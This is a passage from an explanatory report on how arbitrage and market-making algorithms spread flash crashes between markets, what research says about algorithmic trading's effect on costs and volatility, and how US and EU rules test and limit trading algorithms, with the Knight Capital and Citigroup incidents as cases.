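The arbitrageur keeps the $150 wherever the market goes next, as long as the two prices converge. If both settle at the equivalent of 1,050, the contract loses $2,350, but buying back the SPY shares costs $2,500 less than the arbitrageur sold them for. The arbitrageur therefore doesn't need to know whether the future fell because of bad news or because of one impatient seller.

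These sales lower the price of SPY, say to $109.85, while the company shares behind each SPY share are still worth $110.00. Large traders called authorised participants can exchange SPY shares, typically 50,000 at a time, for the company shares held by the fund. If they buy 50,000 SPY shares at $109.85 and sell the company shares at $110.00, they earn $7,500. Other traders can buy SPY and sell borrowed company shares, then reverse both trades when the gap closes. *ETFs, Arbitrage, and Contagion* (Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi, 2012) describes both methods. Both spread the selling from futures to the shares of 500 companies.

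Suppose that selling 5,000 contracts lowers the future's price by 1%, and that an equivalent sale of the fund or the shares would lower their price by 1% too. Someone sells 15,000 contracts.

| Markets linked by arbitrage | Fall in the future | Fall in the fund | Fall in the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Future and fund | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| All three | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Arbitrage gives the seller access to the buyers in all three markets, so the futures price falls only a third as far. But it also lowers the prices of the fund and the shares, whose owners would otherwise have been unaffected.

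Linking the markets also combines their automatic selling rules. If the three markets are equally deep, a sale moves the price a third as much as it did in each separate market, but the rules in all three now respond to the same fall. The feedback gain of the linked market is therefore the average of the three separate gains. For example, if the gain is 0.3 in the futures contract, 0.3 in the fund and 0.9 in the shares, where many investors have placed stop-loss orders, the linked gain is 0.5. The shares become more stable and the futures contract becomes less stable, even though the programs that trade it have not changed.

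### Evidence that arbitrage spread the 2010 crash

Ben-David and colleagues compared the E-mini, SPY and the S&P 500 index second by second between 2:30 and 2:45 p.m. The E-mini fell first, followed by SPY and then the index. For most of the fall, SPY was cheaper than the shares it held, so traders could profit by buying SPY and selling the shares.

They then tested whether this gap predicted the index's next move. When SPY was one standard deviation cheaper relative to the index, the index fell by an extra 0.6 basis points in the next second. The effect shrank to 0.25 basis points when they also included the gap between the future and the index, which explained much more of the variation. Much of the selling probably went from futures to shares without passing through the fund.

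If SPY had stayed one standard deviation too cheap for the four steepest minutes, 0.25 basis points a second would have added up to 60 basis points, about a fifth of the 3% that SPY lost in that time. The gap varied from second to second, so this is only a guide to scale.

The order in which the prices moved doesn't prove that arbitrage was responsible. Traders in the shares may have watched the future and lowered their own bids. Ben-David and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for the latest changes in all three prices, and the result held. But the index uses the last trade in each of 500 shares, so a share that hasn't traded for a few seconds contributes an old price. The index would therefore lag the future even without arbitrage between the two.

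Better evidence comes from the traders, who reported buying futures while selling funds and shares, according to FOW. Long-term investors sold about 80,000 E-mini contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 and bought about 50,000. If arbitrageurs had bought the other 30,000, they would have sold about $1.6 billion of funds and shares to match. By 2:45:28, both markets were running out of buyers. Orders to buy only about 600,000 SPY shares remained, a quarter of the morning's level. They were worth a little over $60 million, close to the $55 million in buy orders left for the E-mini.

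Arbitrage also spreads smaller disturbances between markets on ordinary days. Ben-David and colleagues found that when a fund's price moved away from the value of its holdings, the shares it held tended to move the same way and later reverse. The reversal suggests temporary buying or selling pressure rather than news. They estimated that funds' holdings in a typical company in late 2010 had raised the daily volatility of its shares by 3.4%. Almost all of the effect was in smaller companies, where fewer orders wait in the book. Their conclusion that HFT "can be highly destabilizing" is less certain because they assumed that HFTs did most of the arbitrage, and the price data do not identify who traded.

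Garrison, Jain and Paddrik (2019), in *Cross-Asset Market Order Flow, Liquidity, and Price Discovery*, found that orders in S&P 500 funds and E-mini futures moved together, but only briefly. Even a link of a few seconds can matter during a crash that lasts minutes.

### When arbitrage stops

Arbitrage tends to weaken when sellers need it most. Ben-David and colleagues found wider gaps between the prices of funds and the value of their holdings after volatile periods, market falls and losses by arbitrageurs.

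In the earlier example, if the bid for SPY drops by 50 cents before the arbitrageur can sell, the $150 profit becomes a $100 loss. In the steepest minutes of the crash, SPY lost 50 cents roughly every 36 seconds. An arbitrageur using a price 36 seconds old would have lost money on a trade that looked profitable. Delays in SPY's public price feed made this a danger. The regulators thought arbitrageurs had been "either unable or unwilling" to buy enough.

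Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, examined this failure using Waddell & Reed's own trades. They argue that a breakdown of arbitrage can itself make a market fragile, because a large seller must then rely on the buyers in one venue. In the example above, the 15,000 contracts would lower the future's price by 3% instead of 1%. A seller who had measured price impact on ordinary days, when arbitrage was working, would expect the 1% fall.

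Yueshen summarised their evidence in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. Just before the crash, prices for the same shares no longer matched across trading venues, and the shares in which arbitrage broke down first were also the first to crash. The E-mini then recovered more slowly than SPY. When the gap between them was widest, the lowest offer for the E-mini was more than 100 basis points below the highest bid for SPY. Anyone able to buy the future and sell the fund at those prices would have made over $500 a contract, several times the profit in the earlier example. Either arbitrageurs had left or they doubted they could trade at the prices on their screens.

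Waddell & Reed's algorithm sold most of its contracts after the breakdown, which kept the future cheap. Menkveld and Yueshen estimated that the seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million through poor prices, or 2.4–5.6% of the value of the order. Giving up 1% on all 75,000 contracts would have cost about $41 million, so the gap between the two markets probably accounts for less than half of the loss. The rest must mostly reflect low prices in both markets.

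Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. The breakdown may have helped cause the crash, or the same fears may have driven away both arbitrageurs and market makers, with the arbitrageurs leaving slightly earlier. Yueshen also suggests that a measure of price differences between venues might warn investors three to ten minutes ahead. Before an exchange could rely on this measure, someone would have to count how often it rises on days without a crash, a test that VPIN failed.

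### Shares that trade in many places

A single company's shares can have the same problem, because the bids for them are spread across many separate order books. Suppose ten venues each hold bids for 500 shares near the current price. A program that splits a 5,000-share order among them can sell everything at about that price. If it can reach only two venues, it can sell only 1,000 shares near that price and must sell the rest for much less or wait.

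In a CFA Institute study, Madhavan (2012) measured how widely trading in each security was spread across venues. Shares and funds with more fragmented trading tended to fall further in the flash crash, which helped explain its extreme price moves. Madhavan thought later reforms would help but a different trigger could still cause another crash.

The result is consistent with sellers losing access to scattered bids, but fragmented securities may differ in other ways. Exchange-traded funds accounted for 65% of the trades the exchanges cancelled, and people in the industry mostly blamed market makers who had withdrawn after heavy losses. A crash can also happen without fragmentation across venues, since the E-mini trades on only one exchange.

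### Market makers who learn from other prices

Market makers in a fund look at the prices of its holdings to decide what to bid, and market makers in a share look at the index future. Cespa and Foucault showed in *Illiquidity Contagion and Liquidity Crashes* (2014) how relying on prices from other markets can spread a shortage of liquidity between markets that have no traders in common. They set out the mathematics in an earlier version, *Learning from Prices, Liquidity Spillovers, and Market Segmentation* (2011).

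In their model, the values of two assets, A and B, depend on two pieces of news. Market makers in A know the first piece and market makers in B know the second. Each group tries to infer what the other knows from the price of the other asset. From A's price, market makers in B can extract the signal

δ + λu

where δ is the news they are missing, u is buying or selling for reasons unrelated to value, and λ is the price impact in A. When A is liquid, λ is small and its price mostly reflects news. When A is illiquid, an investor who sells to pay a bill can move the price as much as bad news would.

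With the variance of the news set to 1 and that of u written as σ², the signal removes a fraction R of the uncertainty that market makers in B face, in the simplest case:

R = 1 / (1 + λ²σ²)

The price impact in B is then (1 − R) times what it would be if B's market makers ignored A. If λσ is 0.5, R is 0.8 and the price impact in B is 20% of that level. If λσ doubles to 1, R falls to 0.5 and the price impact rises to 50% of that level. Trading in B becomes two and a half times as expensive, although nothing has happened to B or its market makers.

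The effect then returns to A, because B's price has also become less informative. The total effect is the first effect multiplied by 1 / (1 − G), the same formula as for automatic selling. G is the sensitivity of A's price impact to B's, multiplied by the sensitivity of B's to A's. In one numerical example from 2011, market makers in one asset became 1% less willing to bear risk. Price impact rose by 9–10% in that asset and by about 15% in the other, compared with 1% and 1.5% without the feedback.

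Cespa and Foucault chose those numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and the amplification depends heavily on them. When the market makers' tolerance for risk was about a tenth higher or lower, the multiplier was only a little above 2 rather than nearly 10. For some other values, the two markets can settle at either high or low liquidity. If market makers in B expect A's price to be unreliable, they bid cautiously, which makes B's price unreliable and gives market makers in A reason to be cautious too. Liquidity could then vanish from both markets without any news.

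In the model, if all market makers watch the other asset's price, contagion can take away the benefit of learning from it but can't make either asset less liquid than if nobody watched. If only a few watch, a less informative price in A can even make B more liquid, because those who don't watch have less reason to fear trading against someone better informed.

On 6 May 2010, bids disappeared first from the E-mini, then from SPY and then from the shares, as the model predicts. Arbitrage and market makers' own risk limits would produce much the same sequence, so the crash illustrates the model rather than testing it. Cespa and Foucault suggested studying what happens when a market starts to publish its trades, which changes what outsiders can learn from its prices without changing those outsiders' funding.

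Ordinary investors may also stop buying when they can't see what is happening elsewhere. In *Market opacity and fragility* (2026), Cespa and Vives modelled portfolio managers and hedge funds that trade mainly to reduce their own risks. These traders can profit by buying when they see that others have been selling heavily, but without that information they may unknowingly add to the selling, and market makers have to absorb all of it. Trading halts in many shares created similar uncertainty on 24 August 2015, because arbitrageurs could not reliably value the funds that held those shares. A combined feed of prices from all venues should help, but IESE's *Market liquidity* (2026) points out that the United States has long had one and has still suffered flash crashes.

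### What a test in one market misses

Arbitrage and market-making programs can spread a disturbance into a market where nobody had a reason to sell. This can happen even when the arbitrage program has passed all its owner's tests and the market-making program correctly bids less because a related price has become unreliable.

A disturbance can also change direction as it spreads. *Towards Explaining Exchange Traded Funds' Impact* simulated a market with and without an exchange-traded fund and programs that arbitraged it. Adding the fund and the programs made the underlying shares more volatile overall. When one share had a small flash crash, the price of another briefly rose.

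Arbitrage can make one share rise when another falls. Suppose a fund holds one share of company A and one of company B, each worth $50, and trades at $100. A large order pushes A down to $40, so the two shares together cost $90. An arbitrage program sells the fund and buys both shares, which raises the price of B. Someone testing a program that trades only B would not find the cause of the rise in B's order book. To reproduce the rise, they would also need the order books for A and the fund, and a simulation of the arbitrage programs that trade between them.

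## Whether more algorithmic trading has made markets more fragile

The crashes described so far show how algorithms can deepen a price fall, but not whether markets have become more fragile as automation has grown. Trading could have become cheaper on ordinary days while the rare bad days became worse. Economists know much more about ordinary days because there are so many more of them to study.

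### Trading costs on ordinary days

Trading costs fell as algorithms spread in the early 2000s, but something else could have caused both changes. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008; later version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2011) used a change at the New York Stock Exchange to test whether algorithms had lowered trading costs.

Before 2003, clerks on the trading floor typed in most changes to the best bid and offer. Between 29 January and 27 May 2003, the exchange introduced "autoquote", software that published a new best bid or offer whenever the order book changed. Programs could now react to new prices much sooner, and electronic message traffic in the most active shares rose by about 50%. Because the exchange switched different shares on different dates, Hendershott and colleagues could compare shares that already had autoquote with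 shares that didn't yet, which removed the effect of anything that moved the whole market.

The study covered 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. In the largest fifth of companies, autoquote narrowed the quoted half-spread, which is half the gap between the best bid and the best offer, by 0.50 basis points. It narrowed the effective half-spread, the distance between the price a trader gets and the midpoint of the best bid and offer, by 0.17 basis points. That saves about 80 cents on a trade of 1,000 shares at $45.90, the average price in this group. The average cost of such a trade, measured by the effective half-spread, was about $17 between 2001 and 2005.

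Hendershott and colleagues estimated that an increase in algorithmic trading that cut the quoted spread by 10% also cut depth, the quantity available at the best prices, by about 4%. A large trader would still gain unless the last 4% of the order cost more than three times the usual spread, which the researchers thought very unlikely. Their judgment is reasonable for an ordinary day, but much less so when many people are selling at once.

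For smaller companies they found no clear effect. Most of these shares switched on the last day, which left few comparisons to make.

Boehmer, Fong and Wu (2020), in *Algorithmic trading and market quality*, looked for the same effect in 42 stock markets between 2001 and 2011. They compared the year before and the year after an exchange first offered co-location, which lets traders place their computers next to the exchange's own, in each of the 22 markets that did so. They measured algorithmic trading by the number of messages per dollar traded, since programs send and cancel many orders for each one that trades.

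When algorithmic trading rose by one standard deviation, effective spreads narrowed by 0.7 standard deviations. Institutional investors' prices, measured against the opening price on the day of the order, also improved, but only by about 0.12 standard deviations. Large companies again benefited most, with spreads narrowing about twice as much for the largest third of companies as for the smallest third. Institutions' savings in the smallest third were not statistically significant.

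### Volatility on ordinary days

The same increase in algorithmic trading raised the gap between a share's highest and lowest price of the day by 1.25 standard deviations. This rise in volatility remained when Boehmer and colleagues allowed for company news, trading costs and how predictable prices were, which suggests that it was not just a good sign that prices were responding faster to news. On days when more algorithmic trading went with higher volatility, it also tended to go with wider spreads, though the correlations were at most 0.14.

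The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A year-to-year comparison can't separate the effect of algorithms from that of anything else that changed in the market at the same time, such as the start of a financial crisis. Boehmer and colleagues also compared markets that had introduced co-location with markets that hadn't, over the same days. The effects had the same signs, but the coefficient for the daily price range was only 0.06. The two coefficients may not be on exactly the same scale, but worldwide shocks are less likely to distort the second comparison.

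Other evidence on volatility is mixed. In New York, volatility was lower after autoquote was introduced, but Hendershott and colleagues did not attribute this to the software because the market had been rising for other reasons. Boehmer and colleagues cite a study of 30 Stockholm shares in which high-frequency market makers reduced volatility. Both results could be right, because message counts include both market makers' programs and programs that trade against waiting orders.

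None of these designs could show whether crashes have become worse, because a one-second price collapse barely affects an average taken over months of trading. Researchers studying crashes have to look for them individually.

### Price moves too fast for people

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very short crashes and spikes. They counted cases where a price moved at least ten times in one direction without moving back and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, more than ten per trading day. They published a journal version in 2013.

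Events that lasted more than a second followed a power law, in which doubling the size of a move divides its frequency by a fixed factor, but shorter events did not. For crashes, the change began at about 650 milliseconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to recognise checkmate. Johnson and colleagues concluded that people lose their influence on prices at this speed and the market enters an "all-machine phase".

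Johnson and colleagues explained this with a model in which N traders choose among 2^(m+1) strategies, each based on the last m price movements. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders share a strategy, so their buying and selling mostly cancels out, and the typical price change grows in proportion to √N. If there are fewer strategies than traders, many traders act together, and the typical change grows in proportion to N. Apart from constant factors, 10,000 traders would move the price by 100 units in the first case and by 10,000 in the second. They argued that programs must be simple in order to act within a second, so many end up with the same strategy.

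#### Sweep orders as a simpler explanation

In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) applied the same definition to four volatile months (September to November 2008 and May 2010) and proposed a simpler cause for most of the 5,140 events they examined.

American rules bar an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is showing, but they protect only the best price on each exchange. A trader who wants to trade quickly can send an intermarket sweep order, which one exchange executes immediately without checking prices elsewhere. To use one, the trader must also send orders to the other exchanges for the quantities shown at their best prices.

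Suppose exchange A has bids for 100 shares each at $100.00, $99.50 and $99.00. Exchange B has bids for 100 shares at $100.00 and 1,000 at $99.99. A trader sends A a sweep order to sell 300 shares for at least $99.00 each, and sends B an order to sell 100. This complies with the rules. The price on A falls by 1% within milliseconds, although a bidder on B would have paid $99.99 each for the 200 shares that A's lower bids bought.

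Golub and colleagues found that 68% of the events fitted this pattern. Another 5% came from a similar gap in the rules when exchanges forwarded ordinary orders, and 28% fitted neither. In one example from October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares dropped 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and recovered immediately. The drop consisted of 58 trades, 57 of them labelled as sweep orders.

Johnson and colleagues argued against a regulatory cause because crashes and spikes were about equally common. Sweep orders could still be the cause, since they can exhaust the offers as easily as the bids. If a typical event was caused by one trader's order, the number of events is weak evidence that programs were crowding into the same strategy. The data did not identify who sent the orders. Golub and colleagues thought HFTs were probably responsible because ordinary investors can't send sweep orders directly, but brokers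 can.

These short crashes still did some harm. The gap between the best bid and offer across all exchanges widened from an average of 0.24% of the price in the minute before a crash to 0.58% in the minute after.

The count also depends heavily on how volatile the market is. October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, had 2,919 events, nearly a sixth of the total for all six years. May 2010, the month of the flash crash, had only 491. When ordinary price swings are three times as large, many more of them exceed a fixed limit of 0.8%, whether people or algorithms are trading.

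#### The count in 2014 and 2021

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) extended the count to two later years, using nearly the same definition. Among 100 heavily traded US shares in each year, it found 526 very short crashes and spikes in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, so the number appeared to have almost tripled.

However, 492 of the events in 2021 happened on 28 January, and 444 of those were in American Airlines shares. Traders who had bet against certain companies were rushing to buy back shares that week as prices soared. Without that day, the total for 2021 is 969, still 84% above 2014. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and the difference between them may be due to volatility.

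Henrichs and colleagues also included trading before the market's opening and after its close, when few orders are waiting. Many events happened just after the opening or the close. The spread between the best bid and offer usually widened before an event, and larger jumps tended to follow lower trading volume. They concluded that cancelled orders leave brief gaps in the order book, which an incoming order then exposes. They thought it made no difference whether people or programs cancel the orders. That may be true of a single event, but it doesn't show that people would leave such gaps as often as programs do.

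### A test for steep price trends

A fixed percentage limit treats calm and turbulent markets alike. Christensen, Oomen and Renò (2020), in *The drift burst hypothesis*, developed a test that adjusts for volatility. In simplified form, it calculates

T = r / σ

where r is the net price change over about the last five minutes and σ is the change that recent volatility would typically produce in that time. If a typical five-minute change is 0.1%, a steady fall of 0.5% gives a T of −5. An erratic price that ends the five minutes 0.1% lower gives only −1. The full version gives more weight to the latest prices and estimates volatility over a longer period.

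Christensen and colleagues applied the test every five seconds to six futures contracts: the E-mini, the ten-year Treasury note, the euro, gold, crude oil and corn. The data ran from 2012 to 2017, and from 2010 for the E-mini. The number of "drift bursts", in either direction, depended on how large T had to be:

| Minimum size of T | All six contracts | E-mini only |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5,010 | 549 |
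| 4.5 | 2,101 | 202 |
| 5.0 | 933 | 78 |
| 5.5 | 399 | 29 |
| 6.0 | 167 | 11 |

They expected almost none of these to be false alarms, so any of the rows is a defensible count of unusually steep price moves, even though the first row's count is 30 times the last's.

The number of drift bursts rose by 5–10% a year across the six contracts, a trend unlikely to be due to chance. The number rose in every contract, but in some the trend was too weak to be statistically significant.

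Many of these events were small and only partly temporary. The price moved in the opposite direction after about 72% of them. But in the E-mini, the price fell 0.37% in the average downward burst and regained only 0.08 percentage points in the next five minutes. Far fewer events would count as flash crashes if the definition required most of the fall to reverse.

The test also doesn't depend on why prices moved. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. As traders reacted to the news, the E-mini, the euro and crude oil fell sharply and soon recovered, while Treasuries and gold rose.

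### What each definition leaves out

Gonçalves, Kräussl and Levin, in *Dark Trading and Financial Markets Stability*, applied a much looser definition to 1,342 companies traded on Nasdaq between 2018 and 2020. They divided each day into short intervals, using longer ones for less actively traded shares, and recorded the largest price change within each. An interval counted if its change exceeded that day's average by more than seven standard deviations.

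This gave 221,005 mini flash crashes, or about 55 per company a year. They then removed every event that coincided with crashes in at least 25 other companies, which left 30,942, or about eight per company a year. This made sense for studying a new type of order on one exchange, but it excluded 86% of the events, including the market-wide ones that matter most for the whole system's stability.

| Source | Market and period | Rule | Events |
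|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | US shares, 2006–2011 | Over 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds | 18,520 |
| Golub and colleagues | US shares, four volatile months | Same | 5,140 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 US shares, 2014 and 2021 | Nearly the same | 526 and 1,461 |
| Christensen and colleagues | Six futures, mostly 2012–2017 | T of at least 4.0 or 6.0 | 5,010 or 167 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 1,342 Nasdaq companies, 2018–2020 | Seven standard deviations above average | 221,005, or 30,942 without market-wide events |

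The E-mini's fall on 6 May 2010 would not count under the 1.5-second rule, because it took several minutes. The drift test detects it easily, but could miss a share that drops 1.6% and recovers within a second. Bellia and colleagues found with French shares that rules based on ten-second price changes also miss most falls that build up over several minutes.

The definition also affects how quickly prices seem to recover. Gonçalves and colleagues report an average reversal of 91.8% within ten minutes, but they set out to study temporary moves. Henrichs and colleagues did not require a reversal and found that most prices stayed near their extremes immediately after the event.

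### Whether automation is the cause

Large crashes happened before modern trading algorithms existed. In October 1987, people still traded on exchange floors, and the crash that month also hit countries where few investors used portfolio insurance. But that crash did not reverse within minutes, so it is weak evidence about whether flash crashes are new. Nobody can count the very short crashes from that period because its price records are less detailed than today's.

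The rules of trading also changed as automation grew. In 2001, US exchanges reduced the smallest price step for shares to one cent. Hendershott and colleagues report that depth at the best prices then shrank dramatically. By 2010, American shares traded on 13 public exchanges, in more than 30 private venues and through over 200 dealers. Golub and colleagues blame this fragmentation, together with the gap in price protection, for most very short crashes. But the effects of the rules are hard to separate from those of automation, because without computers nobody could trade on so many venues at once or sweep an order book in milliseconds.

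Fragmentation is a poor explanation for the rise in drift bursts, because all six futures contracts trade on the CME. Automation is a plausible cause, but its effect can't be separated from that of other changes over the same years using a pooled trend. Comparing the contracts would be a better test, because automation grew much faster in metals than in share-index futures. If automation is responsible, drift bursts should have increased faster in gold than in the E-mini.

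Gonçalves and colleagues provide some evidence that speed matters. In 2018, Nasdaq introduced a type of hidden order that could trade only after waiting half a second, and only with other orders of the same type. Shares in which traders used these orders more had fewer mini flash crashes. In 2020, Nasdaq cut the wait to 10 milliseconds, which helped the researchers separate the effect of the delay from the effect of hiding the order. The delay seemed to have the larger effect. But these orders made up only about 1% of Nasdaq's volume, and the exchange published only weekly figures for them, so the result needs confirmation elsewhere.

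The record of the largest crashes is too short to show whether algorithmic trading has made them more frequent. Suppose a crash like that of May 2010 used to happen once every 20 years on average, and automation has doubled the rate to once every ten. If crashes occur independently, the chance of exactly one in a 15-year period is 35% at the old rate and 33% at the new one. Seeing one crash in that time would therefore be almost no evidence for either rate over the other.

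Small flash crashes happen often enough to be counted, but their number may be a poor guide to the risk of a large one. A sweep order that empties one exchange's order book for a single stock has little in common with a wave of selling that affects 500 companies.

### Lower average costs and larger rare losses

Investors who don't trade during a flash crash may lose nothing once prices recover. Those who sell at the bottom, often because a stop-loss order or a lender forces them to, can lose a lot. Most of what they lose goes to the people who buy from them.

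An investor whose stop-loss order sold a share at 59% below its earlier price on 6 May 2010 did not get the share back. That loss equals the saving from autoquote, at 0.17 basis points per trade, on about 35,000 trades of the same size. Even if automation caused all such losses, it would still reduce the average cost of trading as long as fewer than one trade in 35,000 produced one. A study of average costs would then correctly report an improvement, even though the largest losses had become much larger.

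Competition between fast market makers could plausibly cause both changes. It narrows spreads, which leaves each firm with less income to pay for the capital it would need to absorb heavy selling. In 2020, Bellia and colleagues described a similar trade-off between the liquidity HFTs provide in normal times and the harm their trading does in a crash. But they compared the same kinds of traders in different conditions, so their data can't show how far prices would have fallen if slower firms had been making the market instead.

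There is strong evidence that algorithms made trading in large companies' shares cheaper on ordinary days. There is weaker but still fairly good evidence that they increased short-term volatility and made steep price moves more frequent in futures. It is unknown whether they have made the largest crashes more likely, and lower average trading costs are not evidence that they haven't.

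## Tests on single algorithms and halts for whole markets

Regulators have had to write rules without knowing whether automation makes the largest crashes more likely. Some rules require each firm to test its programs and limit the orders they send. Others create circuit breakers, which pause or limit trading for everyone when prices move too far too fast.

### What the rules require of each firm

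The main American rule is the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which took effect in 2011. It covers brokers and dealers that send orders straight to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's systems to reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep the financial limits under its own control, so customers can't switch them off. The firm must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies with the rule.

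The rule does not require a test of the trading algorithm or a kill switch, a control that cancels a program's orders in an emergency. Brokers do test their limits, but those periodic tests do not check the algorithm itself. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, describes the tests as the basis for the chief executive's certificate.

American futures regulation is looser still. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) asked the industry whether it needed uniform rules on testing, order limits and pauses. The CFTC proposed detailed rules in 2015, then withdrew them in 2020 in favour of general principles for exchanges.

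The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, is much more specific. It also remains in force in Britain. Before using an algorithm, a firm must test that it behaves as intended, works in stressed markets and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must run these tests on systems separate from those it uses for live trading. It must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's positions, its orders and the number of exchanges it can reach.

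| | US market access rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the algorithm before use | None | Required |
| Automatic limits on orders | Credit or capital, price, size, duplicates | Price, value, volume, number of messages, repeated executions |
| Kill switch | None | Must cancel any or all waiting orders immediately |
| Monitoring | Immediate reports of completed trades | Real time, with alerts within five seconds |
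| Annual review | Chief executive certifies it | Senior management approves it |
| Test alongside other firms' algorithms | None | None |

Two less obvious requirements of RTS 6 are directly relevant to flash crashes. Firms must adjust their risk limits as liquidity changes, and they must be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorder. If the algorithm is halfway through a hedge, that is harder than cancelling its orders.

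### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, then one of the largest market makers in US shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning because of a fault in its order router, the program that split customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. Knight had installed new router software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August 2012, but a technician had failed to install it on one of the eight servers. On that server, orders for the new programme activated an old function that no longer registered completed trades, so it kept sending more orders.

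In 45 minutes, Knight's router sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. That is about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight's systems had sent staff automated emails about the faulty code before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, Investment Executive reports. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to all eight.

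Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the firm had not linked the tool to order entry, so orders kept going out after Knight had passed its own capital limits.

Some other controls would have done little. A maximum order size would not have stopped Knight, because the 397 million shares it traded averaged only about 100 per order. A loose limit on its net position would not have stopped it either, because its purchases and short sales largely offset each other. Courthouse News quotes the SEC's order as saying that the unwanted purchases came to about $3.5 billion and the unwanted short sales to about $3.15 billion. That is $6.65 billion in total, but only $350 million net.

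Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the market access rule. The penalty was under 3% of the loss, which had already threatened the firm's survival. The rule, which required Knight to review its controls, had been in force for about a year when the loss occurred.

### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the figure into the quantity field instead of the value field, and created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which began selling it in pieces. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what it had received. Share prices fell across Europe for several minutes,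 and Sweden's main index briefly lost almost 8%.

A warning box had appeared on the trader's screen with 711 messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed them all at once. Citigroup had no limit that would have rejected the entire basket, and its monitoring staff were slow to escalate the alerts that followed. The firm lost roughly $50 million on the trades. In 2024 its two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined it a total of £61.6 million.

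The execution algorithm worked correctly, as Waddell & Reed's had in 2010. No test of it would have caught this mistake, because it was designed to sell large baskets gradually. RTS 6 already required a maximum order value, which would have caught the mistake if Citigroup had applied one to the whole basket and made it impossible to override.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

EU supervisors responded to the 2022 crash by jointly examining firms' order limits in 2024. They found that most firms had limits but their quality varied. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published non-binding guidance based partly on that work.

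The guidance distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block warns the trader, who can continue after an active step such as entering the order again. A hard block stops the order, and the trader must not be able to get around it, even by splitting the order into smaller ones. A warning box that a trader can dismiss is therefore not a hard block, however many messages it contains. ESMA expects every firm to have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones.

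The guidance also covers programs that learn. Good practice is to retest an algorithm after retraining it, and to watch for small recalibrations that add up to a large untested change. For example, 50 recalibrations that each make a program sell 1% more after a given price fall would together make it sell 64% more, although each one would look too small to justify a new test.

In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms. All had adequate order limits, and most released new algorithms cautiously, starting with small live trades. Simulation testing was weaker. Some firms' tests were too simple or covered too few market scenarios, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' tests. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic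 trading controls* (2025).

These results are encouraging for failures like those at Knight and Citigroup. They are much less informative about crashes like the one in May 2010, when most programs stayed within their limits.

### Why a test passed alone says little about a crowd

The capacity test in RTS 6 runs a firm's systems at twice their recent peak volumes. It shows whether the systems can handle a busy market, but doesn't measure how the firm's orders would affect that market.

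Simulation comes closer, but a replay of past trading doesn't change in response to new orders. Suppose a recording of an old sell-off contains bids for 10,000 shares within 1% of the price. A firm tests a program that sells 1,000 shares into those bids, and it passes easily. Fifty firms then run the same test with similar programs, and all of them pass because each sells to the same recorded buyers. In a live market, the fifty programs together would need buyers for 50,000 shares.

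The FCA praised firms that quickly added each new market shock to their test data. This makes each test more realistic. But if every firm tunes its programs on the same few crises, the programs may become more alike, and the buyers recorded in the test data would then be an even worse guide to who will buy in a real crisis.

A simulation with many traders can show effects that a single-firm test misses. Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”*, describe an artificial market they had built with a market maker, trend-following programs, and small investors who placed partly random orders. Prices came only from trades among these agents. Once trend-followers' share of the traders passed a threshold somewhere between 60% and 80%, nearly all orders were on one side during large moves and the market broke down. The threshold depends on how the researchers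 designed their traders, so a regulator couldn't adopt it as a limit for real markets.

Neither the US market access rule nor RTS 6 requires firms to test their algorithms together. RTS 6 does require that each algorithm not contribute to disorderly trading, but a firm must judge this from its own tests, even though the answer depends on everyone else's algorithms. A separate SEC rule, Regulation SCI, requires American exchanges and some of their members to take part in joint tests, but these check whether backup systems work after a disaster, not how trading programs affect one another.

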